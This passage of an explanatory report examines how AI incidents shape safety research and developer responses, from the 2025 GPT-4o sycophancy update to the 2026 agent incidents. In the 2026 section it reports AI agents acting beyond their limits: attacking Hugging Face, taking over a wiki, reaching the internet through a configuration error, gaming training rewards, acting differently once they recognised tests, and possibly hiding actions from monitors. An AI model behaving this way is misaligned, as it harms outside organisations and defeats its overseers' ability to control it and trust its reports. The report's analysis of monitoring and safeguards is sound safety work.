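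The institute judged the initial proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the quality of the team. Its announcement doesn't mention recorded incidents. The institute says it is funding the research because methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones. OpenAI gave similar reasons, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The company cited the growing capability and autonomy of AI systems, and wanted to support research that would still matter if current methods stopped working.

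The same announcement promised another round in the summer of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute later said on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme was unlikely that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants. The Hugging Face incident happened that summer. The institute doesn't explain the change, but this fund evidently did not grow in response to the incident.

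The UK AI Security Institute has also funded work closer to AI in use. *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each to protect systems such as financial markets, healthcare and transport from disruption that AI could cause. The institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project and asked for research that would not happen without the money.

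Coefficient Giving, a large American philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, also frames its safety funding around future AI systems. Its 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research opens with the possibility of human-level AI within a decade and the risk that such systems might pursue the wrong goals. The funder expected to spend about $40 million on that round over five months, according to Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*. Its technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants that year, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. In September 2026 it launched *Project Tailwind*, an appeal for people to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns".

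Smaller funders vary more:

- The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give away $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Its top priority is the risk of human extinction, according to Shapira, in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, who advises the fund on grants.
- Coefficient Giving offered a separate $10 million to $30 million for work on how AI affects health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026).
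- Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in computing credits per grant. The company published it a month after the Hugging Face incident became public, and it begins with the question of how to improve a model's defensive cyber skills without improving its offensive ones. But the company presented the grants as a follow-up to its own release of models with open weights.

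Observed failures can shape a funding call even if the call doesn't cite an incident database. *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* lists 21 research areas for the 2025 round, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Researchers know about jailbreaks largely because users of released chatbots kept finding them. Funders rarely cite recorded harms in their funding calls to justify spending, but those harms may still influence it.

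A rise in AI safety funding after the incidents of 2026 would be hard to attribute to them, because stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI may also bring in a lot of new money. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both companies list. Only part of that would go to AI safety. Zvi, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, also expects a wave of donors from the two listings and describes a new platform for coordinating their gifts, with about $20 million in its first round.

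Funding for safety research can also affect what is recorded about incidents. Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan. Part of what outsiders know about that incident therefore depends on earlier spending on safety research. A simple correlation between funding and incident reports would include this effect of funding on reports as well as any effect of reports on funding.

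### A study that could answer the question

A better test would use difference-in-differences to compare types of harm that a new rule made reportable with types that it did not. Researchers could, for example, count papers on each group of harms in the three years before the rule and the three years after it. Because AI research is growing so fast, they should compare growth rates instead of absolute changes.

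| | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable harms | 40 | 100 | 2.5 times |
| Other harms | 50 | 100 | 2.0 times |

The estimated effect is 2.5 ÷ 2.0 = 1.25, or 25% more research on the reportable harms than one would otherwise expect. With many harm types and years, the same idea becomes a regression:

expected papers = exp(a + g + b·R)

Here a is a constant for each harm type, g is the growth common to all types in each year, and R is 1 for a reportable harm once the rule applies and 0 otherwise. The rule's proportional effect is exp(b) − 1. A Poisson regression, which is designed for counts, can estimate it even when some harm types have no papers in a year.

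The 290 papers in the example are far too few to estimate the effect precisely. If papers appear independently of one another, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 24% to a rise of 106%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 25%, researchers would need about 3,000 papers, more than all the safety papers Silva and Oduro found at ten conferences in six years. With 290 papers, researchers could reliably detect only a doubling, which is roughly the size of the jump in safety patents after the CT scanner scandal. A null result from so few papers would therefore be very weak evidence that monitoring has no effect.

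The choice of rule also matters. California's law covers kinds of catastrophe that researchers were worried about before legislators acted, so research on them may already have been growing faster. The US federal practices on control incidents came only months after the Hugging Face attack, so it would be hard to separate the effect of the new reports from that of the attack.

The EU's duties for high-risk systems look more promising. They start on two dates, in December 2027 and August 2028, and no single incident determined the timing. The eight months between the dates are probably too short to show a change in published papers, but might be long enough to show one in companies' internal projects. Companies have known for years that the duties were coming, so some may have responded early. Researchers could check this by seeing whether relevant projects slowed when the EU postponed the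 start from August 2026. The authorities receiving the reports would have no duty to publish them, so the study would mostly test the pressure of having to report, and less what companies learn from their rivals.

The estimate can also show an increase when research has only moved from one topic to another. Suppose each group of harms would have had 100 papers after the rule, but ten papers' worth of work moves from the other harms to the reportable ones. Comparing 110 with 90 gives an increase of 22%, although total research has not changed. Conversely, the estimate is too low if a company responds to the rule by improving a training method that reduces every kind of harm, because research on both groups then rises. The study should therefore report total research alongside the comparison and count general methods separately.

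It would need the following data:

- **Harm types.** One list, fixed in advance, for sorting incidents, papers and company projects. The 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Incident Tracker could be a starting point. The people doing the sorting should not know which harms the rule covers, since authors may simply relabel old work with the name of a reportable harm.
- **Internal research.** Staff hours and computing time spent on each harm type before release, including unpublished work, for several years before the rule.
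- **Reasons.** The full text of papers and project proposals, to see whether they cite an incident.
- **Use.** How much people use each kind of product in each year.
- **Publicity.** The date and press coverage of each incident. Comparing reportable and other harms that received similar coverage would help separate the effect of the reporting duty from the effect of the news.

Only the companies could supply most of this data. They might give it to a regulator or an auditor in confidence even if they would not publish it, and researchers would need only totals for each harm type. Someone would have to start collecting it soon, since companies may not be able to reconstruct in 2029 how their staff divided their time in 2026.

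## Case reports: what AI developers changed after incidents

Companies don't share figures on how their researchers spend their time, so the most direct evidence of what happens inside them is what they publish after something goes wrong. These accounts can show which test missed a failure and which test the company then added, which a count of papers can't. The same questions apply to each case: what went wrong and who noticed, what changed in the work before release and what resources that took, whether the change lasted, and whether anyone outside the company checked.

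### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that users complained. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

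The fault arose in training. OpenAI trains a chatbot partly by scoring its answers on several measures and combining the scores. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes reduced the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main measure and 0.4 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. With 80% of the weight on the main measure, the honest answer scores higher overall, at 0.72 to 0.58. With equal weights, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.60, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

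Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' reactions. None of the release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

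The incident's clearest effect was to bring existing research into use. OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat bad behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, as a reason to block a launch even when user trials look good. In its shorter first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had also promised to refine its core training techniques, which probably required some new research. Its longer account gave no figures for staff or money.

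There is little evidence that the change lasted. By OpenAI's own account, GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less sycophantic. In 2026 the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet its safety standards, so OpenAI does sometimes block a launch. But that decision followed much more serious incidents, and it doesn't show whether the promise of May 2025 would have been enough.

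### Self-harm and emotional reliance

In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Around the same time, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its systems had sometimes failed in sensitive situations, and said it was working to strengthen its safeguards in long conversations.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that the standard safety tests for future models would also cover emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies that do not involve suicide, such as psychosis. The tests had long covered suicide and self-harm.

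OpenAI did not mention the lawsuit in that announcement. The suit may well have sped up the changes, but it can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had already said in May, after the sycophancy episode, that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice would become a larger part of its safety work.

#### From real conversations to a test

OpenAI describes a five-step process for turning what it sees in use into changes to its models:

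1. It maps the kinds of harm and writes a detailed guide to good and bad responses for each kind.
2. It uses real conversations, tests and user research to find where the risks arise.
3. Outside mental health and safety experts review the definitions and policies.
4. It trains the model to respond better and changes the product around it.
5. It measures again, and repeats the work where needed.

Real conversations alone would make a poor test because relevant ones are rare. OpenAI estimates that about one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 100,000 messages would contain about ten. OpenAI therefore also collects difficult conversations in which a model is likely to fail. For each of its three topics, it used more than 1,000 of these to compare the August 2025 version of GPT-5 with an updated version released in October.

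More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI by writing example answers, rating responses or advising on the approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 responses from the new model and older models. The table gives OpenAI's results, and the second row is calculated from the first.

| | Psychosis, mania and similar | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses meeting the standard on the automated test, August → October | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |
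| Fall in failures on that test | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Estimated fall in failures in real use | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired responses according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |

All three methods found an improvement, but the automated test showed by far the largest one for psychosis and emotional reliance. OpenAI used the same written guides to train the model and to track its performance, so the model may have learned to meet the automated grader's criteria more thoroughly than it learned to help people in distress. The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, which should, if anything, have made the improvement look larger, because OpenAI had already reported that the August version of GPT-5 handled mental health emergencies better than GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so their ratings are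 also imprecise.

The results also allow a rough difference-in-differences estimate. OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 system card gives both versions' scores on many kinds of prohibited content. Across nine categories largely unrelated to mental health, such as hate speech and personal data, the average score rose by 5 percentage points. Scores rose by 65 points for mental health and 47 for emotional reliance. Subtracting the general improvement leaves gains of 60 and 42 points.

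This is good evidence that OpenAI directed its work at the new topics. It probably exaggerates how much the model improved, because low scores have more room to rise. If OpenAI chose some of the conversations because the August model had failed on them, a few of those failures would have disappeared by chance in a second test.

OpenAI also changed the live product. It expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks, and it had earlier announced that it would pass some sensitive conversations to a more careful model. These measures can help users without any research on the next model. The new tests matter more to research before release, because OpenAI promised to run them on every later model. Readers can check whether OpenAI has kept that promise by looking for the two topics in later system cards, although the scores will still come from OpenAI itself.

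### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which AI agents acted outside the limits the companies had set, in some cases gaining access to other organisations' systems. The incidents happened mostly during training or testing, so the companies' responses are only weak evidence of how they would treat outside reports about a product already on sale.

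#### Security, delay and research

The companies responded with different kinds of investment. Security work limits what an agent can reach and monitors what it does. Delay sets a developer back and may reduce its revenue, but it produces knowledge only if someone uses the time to learn something. Research investigates why a model misbehaves and how to train a better one. The table also includes work that began before Anthropic found its incidents, because readers could easily mistake that work for a response.

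| Developer and measure | Mainly | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | Security | From April, before it found the incidents |
| Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month | Delay, with quality control | April, before it found the incidents |
| Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Delay, while it built monitoring | After the July incidents came to light |
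| Anthropic trained a model in flawed environments to see what it would learn | Research | Published in August |
| OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | Delay, while it strengthened security | Announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI expanded its automated monitoring | Security | Announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days | Delay, while it strengthened security | September |

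The assignment of 150 engineers is the largest published commitment of staff, but the incidents did not cause it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company began the effort in early April because its models were becoming more attractive to attackers and its own use of agents was growing. The move was temporary, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work by early summer. Some researchers also moved from training new models to safeguards and security. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions the engineers alongside the pauses, so a reader could easily take all of these changes for a response to the July incidents.

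Anthropic told Axios that the pauses were meant to give it time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, both of which are security work. Anthropic also paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and resumed them after asking its partners to adopt new practices.

It is harder to tell how much of OpenAI's slowdown was due to an incident. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold at that point. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its coming model Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities. Concern about Astra might have led OpenAI to pause even without the incident.

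OpenAI said its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors (inference means running a model, as opposed to updating it). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not say what share of its computing it now monitors. If it monitors a tenth of its inference computing, monitoring would add about 2% to the total. If it monitors half, monitoring would add about 10%.

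Delay can also hold up safety research, because researchers need to run the models they study. In August, many projects using Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work first.

#### What the incidents added to research

Anthropic carried out research directly relevant to the incidents. It suspected that models learn reckless behaviour in training environments that reward cheating. To test this, it deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had cheated in, or could have. In simulations, some based on the incidents at OpenAI and in the UK AI Security Institute's testing, this model took harmful actions to get high scores. The same model before this training, and several publicly released models, did not behave as badly.

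This work grew out of an older concern. In February Anthropic had discarded three days of training after noticing that a model was gaming its rewards. During the freeze in April it flagged more than 10% of its environments and repaired them before using them again. The incidents probably made existing research more urgent and gave it better examples. Anthropic did not say whether it assigned more researchers to this work, or how many.

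Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to investigate its own records in July. It searched about 141,000 evaluation transcripts and found three incidents it had not known about. It then used details that OpenAI had published to build its simulations. One developer's public account of an incident thus changed what a competitor looked for and studied, within weeks and without any law requiring it. Anthropic's account describes this kind of learning directly, whereas the medical studies could only infer it from patents and product applications.

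Anthropic later published a fuller assessment of the incidents. It had found a fourth incident and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. The company acknowledged that its testing before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe, and it added tests that recreate parts of the incidents. In one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took such actions about 30% of the time.

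The new tests can't have caused most of that improvement. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs an AI benchmark, had already scored Opus 5 by 24 July, six days before Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents. Anthropic thinks earlier changes to its training are responsible. It is cautious about the 30% because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. A model may act differently in a test built from an incident than it would when the stakes are real.

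#### Repairs in one place, failures in another

Several of the 2026 incidents happened in areas that a developer's earlier fixes had not covered. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internally used model that was built to work alone for long periods. The model did things that OpenAI's existing tests did not check for. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring. The company said that improving the model on these tests also made it behave more safely in use, but published no figures.

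OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day before it acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal use and large training runs, which it considered the most dangerous. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation. Anthropic had a similar gap. It wrote that its security effort in the spring had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

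The earlier repairs were still worthwhile, but a developer that learns mainly from its own incidents will tend to strengthen its defenses where they have already happened. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument that rewarding measured tasks draws effort away from unmeasured ones also applies to security teams.

OpenAI also concluded from the episode that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, so limited release under close monitoring is valuable. The same failures thus led it to add tests before wider use and strengthened its case for learning from use, which is the trade-off the economists describe. Learning from use can be a sensible form of testing when the first users are a few monitored employees, but with 500 million weekly users, as ChatGPT had at the time of the sycophancy episode, the public would be doing much of the testing.

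#### Safety cases, and whether the changes lasted

In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, this time for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its systems and repaired the flaws they found.

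On 28 September, three days before training resumed, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's "aspirational north star" is for these documents to amount to safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public use of a finished model.

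A real requirement of this kind could do more for research than any of the pauses. For example, the guidelines recommend tracking whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and setting thresholds that block further training. If nobody can measure this reliably, the developer would have to research how to do so before continuing training. The FDA's requirement for heart-safety trials of diabetes drugs worked similarly, but OpenAI mainly judges its own compliance.

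By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. By OpenAI's account, the changes were still in place four months after the Hugging Face incident and had grown. But four months is a short time, and new incidents had kept up the pressure throughout.

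Outsiders have checked some of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Reviews like these can show whether safeguards work, but not how much research either company is doing.

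### Where little changed, or safeguards loosened

Strauss and colleagues argue that companies often respond to harm with minimal changes, or make things worse. As their main examples, they say that after the lawsuits over Character.ai's companion chatbots and teenagers' self-harm, Meta allowed its own chatbots to produce explicit content in romantic role-play, and OpenAI removed its image generator's restrictions on imitating real people.

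Meta and OpenAI both defended themselves. When the *Wall Street Journal* reported on sexual conversations with Meta's chatbots in April 2025, Meta replied that the newspaper's use of them was so contrived as to be hypothetical, but said it had taken additional measures anyway. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said the company was moving from blanket refusals to a more precise effort to prevent real harm, and that public figures could opt out of having their likeness generated.

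These examples are weaker evidence than a case in which a company ignores its own record. Those lawsuits were against Character.ai, so Meta at most failed to learn from a competitor, and OpenAI's change concerned a different kind of harm. A developer can also have good reasons to loosen a restriction, since refusals have drawbacks for users too. But the examples show that publicity about a harm does not reliably make the rest of the industry more careful, even when the products are similar.

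In October 2025, Character.ai announced that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots and would fund a new non-profit safety laboratory. Excluding teenagers keeps vulnerable users away from the chatbots without making the chatbots safer, although it may well have been the right decision. Only the laboratory adds to safety research, and it focuses narrowly on AI entertainment.

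Sometimes a company doesn't monitor all the places where harm might occur. Strauss and colleagues observe that Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations while protecting users' privacy, covered people using the company's own app but not businesses that build products on Claude. If one of those businesses built a chatbot for patients or debtors, its failures could be missing from the data that Anthropic's researchers used to choose problems to work on.

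### Which responses become public

AI companies, like the agencies behind the aviation histories, have a reason to publish the responses they are proud of. Suppose a developer changes its tests after 10 of 100 incidents and writes only about those 10. An outsider who reads every account will conclude that the developer changes its tests after every incident, because the accounts don't show that the real rate is 10%.

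Companies also publish more accounts of dramatic events, partly because they have little choice. ChatGPT's users, for example, had already noticed its flattery. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some of the 2026 incidents only after others had made them public. OpenAI officials knew that its agents had taken over a German wiki in the spring and decided not to disclose it. The company later said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

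In September OpenAI began publishing regular reports on unexpected behaviour by its models, starting with six cases dating back to October 2025. It warned that the reports describe individual cases and are not evidence of how often such behaviour occurs. They would be much more useful for judging the effect of monitoring if OpenAI also said how many incidents it logged in the same period, and how many of them led to a new test, a new research project or no change.

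## Detecting small increases in common harms

OpenAI's reports of unexpected behaviour describe individual cases, and so do most AI incident records. Case reports can reveal a harm so rare and distinctive that anyone who sees it looks for a cause. In 1961, for example, doctors in Germany and Australia independently linked the drug thalidomide to limb defects they had hardly ever seen before. But if a product makes a common problem slightly more common, each case looks like the ones that would have happened anyway. Loneliness, depression and false beliefs were widespread before chatbots existed, so case reports could easily miss an increase in them.

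### How many cases a product causes

Among the users of a product who suffer a harm, the share of cases due to the product is

share = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

RR, the relative risk, is the risk among users divided by the risk among non-users. The formula assumes that the two groups are otherwise alike, so that the product explains the whole difference in risk.

In this invented example, a drug with 10 million users raises the risk of both liver failure and heart attacks.

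| | Liver failure | Heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Normal risk | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Relative risk | 50 | 1.05 |
| Cases expected without the drug | 1 | 10,000 |
| Cases with the drug | 50 | 10,500 |
| Extra cases | 49 | 500 |
| Share of cases due to the drug | 98% | 4.8% |

The drug causes ten times as many heart attacks as liver failures, but a regulator would probably notice only the liver failures. Suppose doctors report one case in ten. The regulator receives five reports of liver failure, when even one would have been surprising. It also receives 1,050 reports of heart attacks instead of 1,000. It would receive the same number if the drug were harmless and doctors reported 10.5% of cases. Studying individual heart attacks wouldn't help either, since the drug didn't cause over 95% of them.

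To detect the extra heart attacks, researchers have to compare users with non-users. A standard approximation gives the number of people they need in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] ÷ (p2 − p1)²

Here p1 is the risk among non-users and p2 the risk among users. The values 1.96 and 0.84 give the study a 5% chance of a false alarm if the drug is harmless and an 80% chance of detecting a real increase. With risks of 0.001 and 0.00105, n is about 6.4 million. The table shows how quickly n falls as the relative risk grows, if p1 stays at 1 in 1,000.

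| Relative risk | Share of users' cases due to the product | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 4.8% | 6.4 million |
| 1.1 | 9.1% | 1.6 million |
| 1.5 | 33% | 78,000 |
| 2 | 50% | 24,000 |

The share also matters in court. A person who sues usually has to show that the product more likely than not caused the harm, and some US courts take this to require a relative risk above 2. At a relative risk of 1.05, no patient could win on the statistics alone, even if everyone agreed that the drug had caused 500 heart attacks. In the earlier model of one developer, q (the chance that someone holds the developer responsible) would stay near zero however good the monitoring was, so pressure to do more research would have to come from regulators or customers.

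### Screening a database of reports

Drug regulators have far too many reports to read them all for patterns, so they use a screen called disproportionality analysis. It checks whether a given harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a given drug. Here is an invented example:

| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
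| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Liver failure accounts for 3% of the reports about drug X and 1% of the reports about other drugs. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a proportional reporting ratio of 3. A common rule flags a drug for closer study if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

The method is popular because it needs no data on how many people take each drug, but this is also its main weakness. Thirty reports of liver failure for drug X would be 30 per million users if 1 million people take it and 3 per million if 10 million do, but the ratio is 3 in both cases. A drug that doubled every kind of harm would have a ratio of about 1, because each harm would keep its usual share of the reports. Publicity can also raise the ratio by prompting people to report a particular harm. A drug that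 raised the risk of heart attacks by 5% would almost certainly go unflagged.

AI incident records also lack data on use. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 real-world reports of mental health harms. Most involved ChatGPT, but according to the paper this may simply reflect its market share. The chatbot had validated the user's delusions in almost half of the cases, and the median user had used chatbots for 12 months. Grandiose delusions were 1.7 times as common as paranoid ones, which might indicate sycophancy.

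These reports are useful leads for researchers. A laboratory could reasonably test how its model responds, over a very long conversation, to a user who claims to be a prophet. But the reports can't show whether chatbots make delusions more common, because they leave out people who used a chatbot without harm and people who became delusional without using one. The paper calls for studies that follow people over time.

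### Vioxx

The painkiller Vioxx shows how researchers can find an increase in a common harm. Merck's drug, which the FDA approved in 1999, was meant to relieve arthritis with less damage to the stomach than older painkillers. Some 20 million Americans took it, many of them at an age when heart attacks are common.

The first strong warning came from a trial called VIGOR, published in 2000, in which about 8,000 arthritis patients took either a high dose of Vioxx or an older drug, naproxen. About 0.4% of the Vioxx group had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen group. Merck argued that naproxen was protecting the heart. Nobody could rule this out from VIGOR alone, because no group in the trial took a placebo.

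A later trial, APPROVe, did include a placebo. It tested in 2,586 patients whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patient-years with Vioxx and 0.78 with placebo, a relative risk of 1.92. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

David Graham, a safety researcher at the FDA, and colleagues studied patients in ordinary care, using the records of 1.4 million members of the Californian health insurer Kaiser Permanente who had taken painkillers of this type. In *The Lancet* in 2005, they reported that serious heart disease was 1.59 times as likely with Vioxx as with celecoxib, a similar drug. If that ratio is right, about 37% of the cases among Vioxx users would not have occurred if they had taken celecoxib instead. Even if reports to the FDA had mirrored the true risk exactly, the ratio would have fallen below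 the usual screening threshold of 2.

The number of people harmed is much less certain. In 2004 Graham estimated that Vioxx had caused about 28,000 more heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States than celecoxib would have. The estimate in *The Lancet*, which applied the relative risks from trials to the whole country, was 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease. Merck and some FDA officials disputed Graham's figures. Patients in the trials took the drug every day for months or years, some at high doses, while many ordinary patients took it briefly. Merck also maintained that the risk appeared only after 18 months of use. The published report of APPROVe supported this at first, but a 2006 correction withdrew the claim.

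The finding led to more safety research, including on a competitor's product. The FDA required Pfizer, which sold celecoxib, to test that drug's effect on the heart in a trial that enrolled about 24,000 patients. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system for studying drug safety in the medical data of at least 100 million people, so that the agency would depend less on doctors noticing and reporting individual cases.

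### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

AI companies can look for common harms in their own conversation data. In October 2025, OpenAI announced new mental health tests and estimated the share of users who showed signs of distress in a given week. The last column of the table multiplies these percentages by 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
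|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

(Some people appear in more than one row.)

The figures for psychosis and suicide measure how common these signs are among users, not whether ChatGPT caused them. Many people experience psychosis or suicidal thoughts in any week, and some of them use ChatGPT. The figures could include people whom ChatGPT made worse, helped or didn't affect. If ChatGPT had increased the number of users with signs of suicidal planning by 5%, the share without ChatGPT would have been 0.143% instead of 0.15%. Nobody knows the normal share among such users precisely enough to detect that difference.

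Measurement error could also be larger than the effect. OpenAI compares its task to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 7 users in 10,000 show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 16 users in 10,000, more than twice the true number. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones.

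### Distorted beliefs and delegated decisions

Anthropic has tried to measure a subtler kind of harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user left moral judgments or important personal decisions to the AI. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user later believed or did.

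In 0.076% of conversations, there was severe potential to distort beliefs, such as by confirming a delusion. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. Rates varied greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

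The study also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they had taken an action they seemed to regret, such as sending a former partner a message the AI had written. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably underestimates. A user who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot, and most users who had adopted a distorted belief still held it, so they saw nothing to complain about. An incident database that relies on people noticing harm would miss these cases.

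In a sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, the problem grew between late 2024 and late 2025. It rose sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues could not attribute the increase to any single cause. It took place over several months, and users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different users may have started rating conversations.

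The measurements did lead to an experiment on training. Users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with disempowerment potential, so the researchers tested a preference model, the component that scores a chatbot's answers during training. On 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, selecting the answers that the model scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were. This kind of training would therefore probably not remove the problem on its own. A developer could work on improving the training before its next release, even without knowing how many people the current model has harmed.

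### Randomised studies of chatbot use

Researchers have started running randomized experiments to find out how chatbots affect people. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The team, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation.

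People who used ChatGPT more each day ended the study lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than those who used it less, after adjusting for their starting levels. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so people who were becoming lonelier may have chosen to talk to it more. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, reports that the questions the team registered in advance concerned voice and topic. Every participant used a chatbot, so the study can't show how using one compares with not using one.

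*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) did include that comparison. For 21 days, 183 people spent at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. But with about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more (the standard deviation measures how much scores vary between people). An effect a quarter of that size could matter a great deal across hundreds of millions of users.

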